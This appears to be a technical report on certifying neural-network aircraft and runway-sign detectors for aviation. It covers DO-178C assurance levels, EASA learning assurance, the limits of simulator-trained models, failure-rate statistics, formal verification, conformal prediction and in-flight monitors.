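|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Shows signs to the pilots, who keep watching outside | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew or brakes automatically, for example before the aircraft crosses a holding position without permission | C |
| Autonomy | Supports taxiing without a pilot | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

The DAL D variant uses a YOLOv2 network trained on images from FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. A single network was enough because the tracing and coverage objectives it could not meet do not apply at that level.

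They do apply at DAL C, so the team added a second network that was as different as possible, a Faster R-CNN detector with a different internal structure, trained on X-Plane images. A different person wrote it in a different programming language. The team's requirements also call for separate hardware and separate people to verify each network.

Both networks process the same camera image, and a safety monitor compares their outputs. It passes on the YOLOv2 result only if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that with this arrangement, which engineers call architectural mitigation, each network needs only DAL D while the system as a whole reaches DAL C.

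The team analysed 23 DO-178C and related objectives that DAL C adds. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network models instead of the final executable code, and justified the other five by using two networks. Those five include tracing the low-level requirements and showing that tests cover them, which cannot be done with a single network.

The DAL C claim therefore depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the boxes agree, with an average IoU of 0.66, but not how often both networks are wrong about the same image. If each network fails on 10% of images and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If half of each network's failures instead have a shared cause, such as fog, both fail on about 5%. Both networks learned from simulated images, so anything that flight simulators draw badly could affect both.

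The limit of 0.32 also has little to do with safety, because the team chose it to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. The curve they fitted to their results implies that about 2% of images fall below it. Two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by half their width and still pass. This may be harmless for a sign, because the networks must also agree on its type, but a traffic detector with a single "aircraft" class has no such second check.

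The same arrangement would suit a DAA system poorly, because missing an aircraft is a more serious error than reporting a false one. The monitor withholds an answer when the networks disagree, which helps a system that might otherwise misread a sign but would make a collision-avoidance system miss more aircraft. If two detectors each find 90% of aircraft and their misses are independent, both find a given aircraft only 81% of the time, so requiring agreement raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%. Accepting a detection from either network would raise recall to 99%, but would also pass the false boxes from both to the controller.

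### What blocks DAL A and B

Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous variant to future work. If pairing two networks again raised the level by one step, a DAL B system would need two DAL C networks, and a DAL A system would need two DAL B networks. Each network would then have to meet on its own the objectives that pairing was meant to make unnecessary.

More objectives apply at DAL A and B, and people other than the developers have to check more of the results. The stricter code coverage required at these levels is as uninformative for a network as the coverage required at DAL C. Authorities lack a measure of whether the tests have covered the network's behaviour.

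Test results alone can't fill the gap. For large airliners, hazardous failures, the class associated with DAL B, are usually limited to about one in 10 million flight hours. By the 3/T rule used earlier for false alerts, a developer would need 30 million hours without a failure to support that figure. Nobody can test conventional software for that long either, which is partly why DALs exist. Its developers rely instead on requirements, reviews and tracing, which are kinds of evidence that a network lacks.

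SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, that has the same limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for a level stricter than DAL C. The committee describes this as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit applies to the item that contains the network, so a DAL B system made of two independent DAL C networks might still be possible.

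### Learning assurance

EASA addresses the missing evidence through learning assurance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* as all the actions that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the learned component reaches its required performance. EASA arranges these actions in a W-shaped process. The usual V-shaped diagram of aviation development runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds steps for preparing data, training the network and verifying what it has learned.

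EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera systems for aircraft, set out the W-shaped process in two reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020 and 2021). The first used visual landing guidance as its example, and the second covered visual traffic detection. EASA later built the approach into its Concept Paper on machine learning. Issue 02 of that paper, from 2024, is guidance that an authority can apply to a particular project, but EASA states that it is not yet definitive.

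#### Concept of operations

The developer first identifies the system's users, their tasks and the limits within which the system will work. Werner and colleagues recommend describing typical situations step by step, including some in which the system is outside its intended conditions. For example, a drone might fly into haze too thick for its camera.

EASA also asks the developer to break the system down into functions and allocate each one to a component. This step needs no images, so reliance on simulation doesn't affect it, but it can still expose a weak design. In the Corso and Smyers systems, for example, no component could supply the altitude and closing time of a non-cooperative intruder.

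#### The operational design domain

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the operating conditions for the whole system, from the ODD, which describes those for the learned component in more detail. Car makers use "ODD" for what EASA calls the operational domain, so its meaning can vary between papers. EASA's guidance requires the developer to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operational domain where possible.

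The table illustrates this for a camera-based detector. The widths are for a Cessna and the 60-degree, 640-pixel camera assumed earlier.

| Operational domain | Detector's ODD | What AVOIDDS contains |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic from 500 m to 5 km away | Intruders from 12 pixels wide down to about 1 | Almost none beyond 2 km |
| Daylight | Height of the Sun and its angle from the camera's axis | One winter day, 08:00 to 17:00 |
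| Visibility of at least 5 km | Contrast between the intruder and its background | Six cloud settings, no mention of fog |
| Light aircraft and gliders | Wingspan, shape and colour | Three powered aircraft |
| Camera fixed to a working drone | Blur, noise, lens dirt and compression | Clean rendered images |

A developer with only simulated images can write a complete ODD and show which parts of it the images cover. The last row is the difficult one because the real camera is part of the ODD. A simulator can imitate the camera's blur and noise only after someone has measured them on the real camera.

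Werner and colleagues tried their method on a collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress the ACAS X tables, and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same use case. An ODD is easier to define for this system than for an image detector, because the inputs to an ACAS X network are a few physical quantities, such as altitude and speed, and the developer can give each one a range. The inputs from a camera image are pixel values, and none of them directly measures visibility or the height of the Sun. The detector can therefore be outside its ODD while every pixel value is in range.

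#### Data requirements

The ODD determines what data the developer needs. The data must be complete, meaning that they include every part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that they reflect how often conditions occur in service. The test data must also be independent of the training data.

Simulation makes completeness easier to achieve, because the developer can render any condition the simulator supports. It also makes the result easy to document. In the runway-sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with its airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset, and linked the tags to written requirements. Their software then counted how many images met each requirement.

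Such counts can make a small data set look more complete than it is. The study specifies three airports, four types of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, height and offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. The table of counts lists 552 images with a distance tag, so even if each image showed a different combination, they would cover fewer than half. The developer needs to decide which combinations matter and count the images for each of those, as well as for each separate condition.

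Representativeness is harder to show. A developer can take the mix of aircraft and approach directions from real traffic records and use it to weight the simulated results. AVOIDDS, for instance, has equal numbers of Cessnas, King Airs and Boeing 737s. If the expected traffic were 80% Cessnas and 20% King Airs, the baseline's recall would be

0.80 × 0.844 + 0.20 × 0.897 = 0.855

instead of the published 0.907. Weighting corrects the mix of conditions, but it cannot show that a simulated Cessna looks like a real one to the network.

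Test data can also be more or less independent of training data. Smyers and colleagues kept separate test images but used X-Plane to render both the training and test sets, so their test can show whether the detector memorised training images, but not whether it relies on how X-Plane draws aircraft. Test images from another simulator would be more independent, and images from a real camera would be better still.

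Labels need review as well. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the data sets as high-level requirements because the images define what the network learns to do. On this view, a wrong label is a wrong requirement. For example, the AVOIDDS program can put a box around an aircraft hidden in cloud, which amounts to requiring the network to detect something no camera can see.

#### Training

EASA asks the developer to describe the network's architecture and lists the trade-off between bias and variance among the challenges its guidance addresses. A network with high bias is too simple or rigid to learn the task, while one with high variance changes too much depending on the data used to train it. Repeated training runs show part of this variation.

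A developer can document all of this equally well with simulated and real images. Simulation can even help by supplying a fresh training set for each run. But if every set comes from the same simulator, the variation between runs will not show how much the choice of simulator matters.

#### Verification of the trained model

The developer now has to show that the network performs well on images it has not seen. This is the core of the performance argument in the EASA and Daedalean reports. They draw on statistical learning theory, which sets limits on how far a network's average error on new images can differ from its measured error. For a network tested on n independent images, a standard limit on the difference is

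√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 7,200 images and δ = 0.05, it comes to 0.016. If the AVOIDDS test images are independent, the baseline's true recall is therefore between about 0.89 and 0.92.

"True recall" here means recall on an unlimited supply of images from the same source with the same mix of conditions. For AVOIDDS, that source is X-Plane, so the formula doesn't cover real images. Adding a million more simulated images would nearly eliminate the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't change the sim-to-real gap.

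A developer could try to avoid a separate test set by calculating an upper limit on the error rate from the network's error on its training images. That limit has to allow for the network's ability to fit almost any data. The Smyers network has 11.2 million parameters and was trained on 64,800 images. For a network of that size, the simplest limits of this kind exceed 100%, which makes them useless.

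The argument also concerns average error on single images. Misses in successive images can share a cause, so the developer needs a separate argument to extend the result from images to encounters, using data from real flights to show how misses cluster.

Testing robustness is a better use for simulated images. DO-178C already requires tests with abnormal inputs, and a program can easily add dead pixels, overexposure or a blocked lens to thousands of images. These tests can reveal weaknesses to fix, but passing them is convincing only if the simulated faults resemble real ones.

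#### Implementation on the target hardware

Developers usually train a network on a powerful computer and then convert it to run on the smaller one on the aircraft. The conversion may round the parameters to fewer digits or replace parts of the software. Either change can move a weak detection's score below the confidence threshold.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest back-to-back testing, in which the developer runs the trained model and the final code on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Simulated images are well suited to this because the test only compares two versions of the same network. The developer should still include real images of faint, distant aircraft, since rounding is most likely to affect the output there. Tests on the target hardware must also show that the detector always finishes in time, even when an image produces so many candidate boxes that removing duplicates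 is slow.

### What the simulator has to prove

Aviation standards treat software that helps develop or test other software as a tool. If nobody checks the tool's output, the developer may have to qualify it, that is, show that it works reliably for that purpose. EASA (2026) applies this principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that otherwise the evidence should match the risk. The same reasoning suits X-Plane, although it is not an AI-based tool.

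The evidence needed depends on how the developer uses the simulator. If it supplies only training images, a detector trained on bad images should do badly in a later test with real ones. That test indirectly checks the simulator's output, so the developer may need little separate evidence about the simulator. If the simulator also supplies the test images, there is no such check, and an error in the rendering can hide an error in the detector.

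A developer who wants credit for simulated tests would need to support at least the following:

- **Labels.** The boxes match an independent calculation from the positions of the camera and the aircraft, and a person has confirmed on a sample that the aircraft is visible.
- **Camera.** The simulated resolution, lens, noise, exposure and compression match measurements of the real camera.
- **Detector response.** The detector finds and misses the same aircraft in real encounters and in simulated copies of them.
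- **Configuration.** The developer has recorded the versions of the simulator, scenery, aircraft models and plug-ins, and repeats the checks when any of them changes.

The third item is the most important and the most expensive, because it needs real encounters for each main condition in the ODD. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that X-Plane is also used in pilot training, which is some evidence that people find its scenes realistic. But a network can depend on fine details that a pilot would never notice.

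### Rules and standards in October 2026

EASA's formal rulemaking task on AI is RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Concept Paper Issue 02 as a basis and divide the work into a general framework, guidance on how to comply, and changes to the rules for individual areas of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on initial airworthiness and unmanned aircraft.

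EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

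| Document | Status | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal awaiting EASA's responses to comments | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning that ends before deployment, up to DAL C, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management |

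EASA's AI levels, which are separate from DALs, describe how a system shares work with people. A Level 1 system, such as a camera that highlights traffic for a pilot, assists a person. A Level 2 system can decide or act under human oversight. A drone that avoids traffic while a remote pilot supervises might be Level 2. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that manoeuvres before anyone could step in looks more like Level 3, which the November 2025 proposal does not cover.

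Proposed Issue 03 does, and EASA (2026) mentions operations in which the human user is remote or absent in its announcement of the proposal. Issue 03 was still a proposal when EASA described it to the September conference, so a developer of a fully automatic DAA system can see what EASA is considering but has no final rules to follow.

ED-324/ARP6983 is also late. SAE and EUROCAE began their joint work in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explained why existing standards were not enough. The first SAE ballot on the new standard drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but that date seems to have slipped, since EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An ordinary YOLO detector fits the draft's technical scope, because its training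 is supervised and ends before the aircraft flies.

The FAA appears not to have published an equivalent to EASA's proposal. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that finish learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in service, and favours an incremental approach. The FAA also worked with Daedalean on a 2022 research report that applied the W-shaped process to a neural network for runway landing guidance. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. For now, a US applicant would probably have to agree with the FAA on acceptable evidence for each project.

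### Has anyone certified a learned traffic detector?

There seems to be no public record of a learned traffic detector being certified at any DAL. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. That does not rule out an individual approval, because EASA can apply its Concept Paper to a single project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant and the authority will settle an unusual question. The Runway Sign Classifier is a research exercise in which Dmitriev and colleagues assessed their own compliance. They describe no review by an authority, so it does not count as a precedent.

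The easiest place to start would be a Level 1 aid at DAL D that points out traffic to a pilot who remains responsible for looking. The existing standards may be enough for such an aid, and it could record real encounters during ordinary flights. The recordings would give developers some of the real test images that simulation cannot replace, but few of the close encounters that matter most.

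## What tests, proofs and in-flight monitors can show

A developer can run test encounters, search for failures, prove properties of the network, or add monitors that check it in flight. Each method supports a different claim, and some claims cover less than they appear to.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system avoids an NMAC in all of N independent test encounters. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large N it is close to

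p = 3/N

Smyers and colleagues ran 8,640 encounters, and their baseline failed in 14%. If none had ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the true failure rate could have been as high as 3/8,640, or about 3.5 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With one failure, the numerator would be 4.7, and with two it would be 6.3.

The limit applies only to encounters from the same simulator with the same mix of conditions, and it is an average across that mix. With 30 encounters for each combination of conditions, the limit for any one combination would be about 9.5% even with no failures. If the developer retrains the detector after a failure, the count of encounters restarts from zero.

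### From encounters to flight hours

Aviation requirements often limit failures per flight hour instead of per encounter. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, a paper from a group in Israel, cite guidance that an "extremely improbable" failure should happen no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). To compare a test result with such a limit, a developer needs two more numbers:

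collisions per flight hour = λ · p · c

Here λ is the number of encounters per flight hour that would end in an NMAC without the system, and c is the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision. The Stanford review of collision avoidance puts c below one in ten, so the table uses 0.1. The values of λ are examples.

| Encounters on course for an NMAC | Collisions per hour at the limit of a clean AVOIDDS test | Collisions per hour at the baseline's 14% | Clean encounters needed to support 10⁻⁹ |
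|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,000,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 |

For comparison, the mid-air collision rate for US general aviation is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test of 8,640 encounters with no failures would support a lower rate in quiet airspace but not in busy airspace. The 3 million encounters in the first row would require 150 million rendered images, at one image per second for 50 seconds per encounter. ASTM F3442 does not need λ because it limits the risk ratio, which equals p for the AVOIDDS encounters.

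The other layers of protection (airspace design, air traffic control and the other pilot's eyesight) reduce λ, the rate of encounters that reach the camera system. But the encounters they fail to prevent are not typical. If haze stopped the other pilot from seeing the drone, it will probably affect the drone's camera too. The developer should therefore measure p in these kinds of encounter.

### Searching for failures

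Random testing spends most of its time on encounters that the system handles easily. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on prototypes of ACAS X, looks for failures deliberately. It works as follows:

1. The simulator starts an encounter. At each time step, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a turn by the intruder, a drop in contrast or a missed detection.
2. The system under test responds, and the aircraft move.
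3. At the end, the search program receives a score: the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, minus a penalty. The penalty is zero for an NMAC and otherwise grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
4. The program uses the score to choose better disturbances in the next encounter, usually by reinforcement learning.

The penalty guides the search towards a failure before the program has found one. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so more likely failures score higher. In the earlier head-on example, the detector misses the intruder in all three useful images with a probability of 0.063, which scores −2.8. A failure that needs one miss with a probability of 0.35 and a sudden descent with a probability of 0.01 scores −5.7. The search would favour the three misses, which are also the more urgent problem for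 the developer.

Adaptive stress testing finds examples but does not estimate how often failures happen. Importance sampling does. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

Suppose haze affects 1% of encounters, and the system fails in 20% of those and never in clear air. The true failure rate is then 0.2%. In 1,000 ordinary encounters, the tester would expect two failures, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.14 percentage points. If half of the 1,000 encounters have haze instead, the tester would expect about 100 failures, each weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The expected estimate is still 0.2%, but its standard error falls to about 0.02 points. Ordinary sampling would need about 55 times as many encounters to match that precision.

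The gain from importance sampling depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. In this test, a clear-air encounter has a weight of 1.98, so a single unexpected failure there would double the estimate. If the test contains no white gliders against cloud, the estimated failure rate can be too low even though its standard error is small.

A search that finds no failures does not prove safety either. The 3/N limit does not apply, because the search program did not draw its encounters at random from the encounter model. The search may also have stopped too early or left out a disturbance that would have caused a failure. A failure found by the search is useful evidence once the developer has checked that it is real. This check is needed because the program could get a high score by, for example, placing the intruder inside a cloud, where no camera could see it.

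### How bound propagation proves a property

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tested. The set usually contains every image that differs from one starting image by at most a small amount at each pixel.

Bound propagation replaces each input with a range and calculates a range for every later value. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The first layer calculates a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The output is the first value minus the second, so it must lie between 0 and 0.8. If the requirement is an output below 0.9, these bounds prove that the network meets it for every pair of inputs in those ranges.

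The calculated range is wider than necessary. The output always equals 2b, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6, but the calculation treated a + b and a − b as unrelated. It therefore could not prove that the output stays below 0.7, although it does. In a network with many layers, the extra width builds up until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

Better methods express each value as a linear formula of the inputs, which keeps track of such relationships. If the resulting range is still too wide, a branch-and-bound search splits the problem into smaller ranges and checks each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combine both methods and run on graphics processors.

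### Why boxes are harder than classes

To verify a classifier, a tool has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score. For a detector, it has to show that at least one box stays above the confidence threshold, overlaps the aircraft enough, and survives duplicate removal.

Overlap is difficult to verify because IoU is a ratio of areas, while most verifiers work with linear formulas. In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found an exact solution for a single box. Moving one edge of the predicted box towards its true position raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when each edge is at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The table compares this method with ordinary interval arithmetic for two invented cases.

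| True box | Range of each predicted edge | Lowest IoU by interval arithmetic | Exact lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 by 40 pixels | 2 pixels either way | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 6 by 6 pixels | 1 pixel either way | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Even the exact method cannot prove that the small box meets the usual overlap requirement of 0.5, because an error of one pixel at each edge could bring the overlap below that. For distant aircraft, a proof about overlap requires box edges that move by no more than a fraction of a pixel.

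Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes, also complicates verification because its result depends on which of two overlapping boxes scores higher. If one box could score 0.60 to 0.70 and its neighbour 0.65 to 0.75, NMS could remove either one, so the verifier has to consider both outcomes. A YOLO network has thousands of boxes. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using a runway detector that outputs only one box, and leave NMS and YOLO to future work.

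### What verifiers have handled so far

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic runway images, each 256 pixels square. They counted a box as stable if its IoU provably stayed at 0.5 or more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step in an 8-bit camera's output is about 0.004.

| Change to the image | Size of change | Boxes proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at each pixel | 0.0004 | 97% |
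| | 0.0008 | 28% |
| Same brightness shift at every pixel | 0.004 | 94% |
| | 0.008 | 67% |
| Contrast | 1% | 83% |
| | 3% | 38% |

The noise in the first row is about a tenth of the smallest step the camera can record. The boxes that were not proved stable may still be stable, since a proof can fail because the calculated range was too wide. Ordinary interval bounds through the network did not prove any box stable. Cohen and colleagues also found that their detector was least stable when the runway was far away, which suggests that detectors may have similar trouble with distant aircraft.

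Whether a tool can verify a network depends on more than the network's size. The layer sizes that Cohen and colleagues publish imply about 17 million parameters, more than YOLOv5s has. But their network has only three convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers, while YOLOv5s has dozens of layers through which the ranges can widen.

The verification competition includes a YOLOv2 detector, but with a much smaller network for extracting image features and an input of only 52 by 52 pixels. With the 60-degree camera assumed earlier, a Cessna 1 km away would be half a pixel wide in such an image. Verifiers must prove that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, this property includes no overlap requirement and no duplicate removal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025)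 describes a network of the same size, so the benchmark was no closer to a working detector a year later.

A second detector, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million input values, which matches a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. It is probably the YOLO detector for maritime search and rescue that Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) proposed as a test for verifiers in *Benchmark*. *Benchmark* defines properties that cover only changes near the objects in the image. Fewer than half of the teams in the 2026 competition voted to include either detector in the main track.

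Networks with a few physical inputs are much easier to verify. The competition's ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, and tools have about two minutes to check each property. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues compared both kinds of network at Boeing. One predicts collisions from eight numbers for the positions, headings and speeds of two vehicles, and their verifier completed every check on it in under a second. The other classifies 255-by-255-pixel images and has about 100,000 neurons. The verifier proved the network's classifications stable for all 20 test images against changes of 0.0001, for six against 0.001, and for none against 0.01. At 0.01, it found counterexamples for ten images and ran out of time on the other ten after two hours each.

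Verifiers also produce incorrect results. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool had one and the fourth-placed tool had 94, although these counts include missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the rounded version on an aircraft, at least when an output is very close to the limit. An authority would probably ask the developer to qualify the verifier as a tool or check its proofs independently.

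### The Airbus runway-object classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) is the closest industrial study. It examines a prototype Airbus classifier that labels each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights and cropped images centred on objects on the ground. The classifier has about 8,000 neurons and takes greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It correctly labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85%).

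Elboher and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to correctly classified images would not alter their labels. The noise and brightness results cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the limit of 80 hours per image.

| Change to the image | Size of change | Images proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at each pixel | 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 (21%) |
| | 0.10 | 14 of 1,097 (1%) |
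| Same brightness shift at every pixel | 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) |
| | 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) |
| Contrast | 10% | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) |
| | 50% | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |

They saved time by deducing the answers to nearly 60% of their questions without running the verifier. A larger range of changes includes every smaller one, so a proof for noise up to 0.10 also covers noise up to 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 also counts at 0.10.

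The classifier seems far more sensitive to noise than to brightness. Elboher and colleagues find this reassuring because outdoor lighting is harder to predict than camera noise, but the noise test is also stricter. The brightness test varies one number, while the noise test varies 1,024, one for each pixel, and the verifier searches for the worst combination. Random noise from a real sensor is very unlikely to form that pattern, so the noise figures do not measure how often a real camera's noise would change the label.

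The study shows that verification can produce definite answers for a small aviation network trained on real images. It does not cover locating objects, because every image is already centred on one. The proofs also do not help with the 197 images the classifier got wrong. Airbus does not plan to use this network in a product.

### Why these proofs do not reach the real sky

The proofs above for image networks cover small changes to particular images. If those images come from X-Plane, a real photograph of the same scene will almost certainly differ from them too much for any of the proofs to cover it.

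Cohen and colleagues proved nearly all their bounding boxes stable under noise of 0.0004, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even a small movement of the aircraft can change pixels by much more than this. If a dark aircraft differs from the sky by 0.3 and moves one pixel to the left, some pixels at its edges change by 0.3, which is 750 times that noise.

Verifiers can also model camera movement directly, but so far only when the movement is tiny. MetaRoom, an indoor benchmark in the competition, uses movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. One pixel on the assumed aircraft camera spans about 0.1 degrees, or 400 times that rotation.

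A more promising method feeds the network images generated by a second network. In one competition benchmark, the combined network takes as inputs an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that vary the scene. The verifier can then check a controller over a range of physical positions instead of a range of pixel values. An equivalent for collision avoidance would take the intruder's range and bearing as inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that those images include what a real camera would see.

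### Conformal prediction for boxes

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to each box, based on the detector's measured errors. It treats the detector as a black box, so it works with any version of YOLO. The steps are:

1. Collect n calibration images in which the detector found the aircraft, one from each of n separate encounters.
2. For each image, find the smallest number of pixels by which the predicted box must grow on every side to contain the true box.
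3. Sort these n margins from small to large and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
4. In flight, enlarge every box by that margin.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the developer takes the 90th smallest margin. If that is 2 pixels, a box 6 pixels wide grows by 2 pixels on each side, to 10 pixels. By the earlier formula, a Cessna that appears 10 pixels wide is about 610 metres away, compared with 1,016 metres for the original box. The controller can use 610 metres as a cautious estimate of the range.

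The enlarged box will contain the true one with a probability of at least 90% if the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that the new encounter comes from the same source as the calibration encounters, so their order carries no information. This guarantee does not depend on how the detector works or how its errors are distributed.

The 90% coverage is an average over conditions. It could be 95% for aircraft against the sky and 50% for aircraft against the ground, if one aircraft in nine appears against the ground. The developer can calibrate each condition separately, but each then needs its own images. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 images per set, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

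Margins can only enlarge the boxes a detector produces, so they don't help with aircraft it misses. If the detector finds 90% of aircraft and the enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, only 81% of all aircraft end up inside a box. Developers can limit misses by using a related method, conformal risk control, to choose the confidence threshold. For a miss rate of at most 10% with 99 calibration encounters, the developer picks a threshold at which the detector misses no more than nine. There may be no such threshold if many of the aircraft are too faint to detect.

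If the calibration images are simulated and the flights are real, the guarantee no longer holds because the two sets of images are not exchangeable. Suppose a 2-pixel margin covers 90% of simulated aircraft but only 60% of real ones. The calculated coverage would still be 90%, and no one could detect the error from the simulated data alone. Statisticians can correct for some differences by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble those in flight. This correction fails if the real images have features that no simulated image has.

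Calibrating with real images solves this problem. The example uses 99 real encounters, far fewer than the 385 needed earlier to measure recall to within 3 percentage points. But 99 encounters are too few to support very low failure rates. For α = 0.001, the developer needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

An in-flight monitor has to identify when the detector may not be working and trigger a safe response. This does not require proof that the detector always works.

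The DEM monitor of Katz, Levy and colleagues tests whether the network's label for an image is stable. It runs the network on many slightly altered copies of the image and counts how many get the same label as the original. If too few do, it flags the label for a person to examine. The developer sets the size of the changes and the required count in advance, using normal images and images altered to fool the network.

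Katz, Levy and colleagues report that, for some types of object, DEM distinguishes the altered images well enough to meet aerospace requirements. That is a strong claim for a test on image classifiers. By the 3/N rule, even 10,000 images without an error cannot establish a failure rate below 3 in 10,000.

Their method is also poorly suited to collision avoidance. A person cannot review flagged images in the last seconds before a collision, and every altered copy needs another run of the network. More importantly, the method flags images for which the detector's answers are unstable, but in thick haze a detector can be consistently wrong. An aircraft too faint to detect in the original image will probably be too faint in all the slightly altered copies as well.

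Other monitors compare each image with the training images. They may compare brightness, sharpness and contrast, or the values in one of the network's inner layers. Such a monitor could detect a dirty lens or haze outside the operational design domain.

If all the training images came from a simulator, however, the monitor may flag every real image as unfamiliar. The developer would then have to loosen its limit until normal flights passed, and it might no longer react to haze. The developer should therefore set the limit using images from real flights. Even a monitor that wrongly flags only one image in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour at 10 images per second.

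### When no box could mean a missed aircraft

Comparing detections across frames can catch some errors. A real intruder should not jump across the image or vanish in clear air, and its bounding box should grow steadily if it is on a collision course. If a track breaks these rules, the software can keep the aircraft in memory and warn the controller. But these checks only work once the aircraft has been detected at least once.

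A detector draws no box when the sky is empty and also when it misses an aircraft. Since most images contain no aircraft, drawing no box is nearly always correct, even for a bad detector. If one image in 100 shows an aircraft and false boxes are rare, a detector with a recall of 0.90 is wrong in about 0.1% of the images where it draws no box. With a recall of 0.50, it is wrong in about 0.5%. A monitor that tracked only how often the detector was right would give the two detectors nearly the same score.

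A developer could test the detector in flight against aircraft that broadcast their positions by ADS-B. The software can calculate where each aircraft should appear in the image and check whether the detector finds it. This tests the detector on real aircraft, in the current weather and through the actual camera. However, gliders and ultralights, which the camera is most needed to detect, are the least likely to broadcast.

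The software could also add a small artificial aircraft to a copy of the current image and run the detector on that copy. If the detector misses the artificial aircraft, the system can assume a shorter detection range. This would work even when no other traffic is nearby, but the artificial aircraft would have to be about as hard to detect as a real one.

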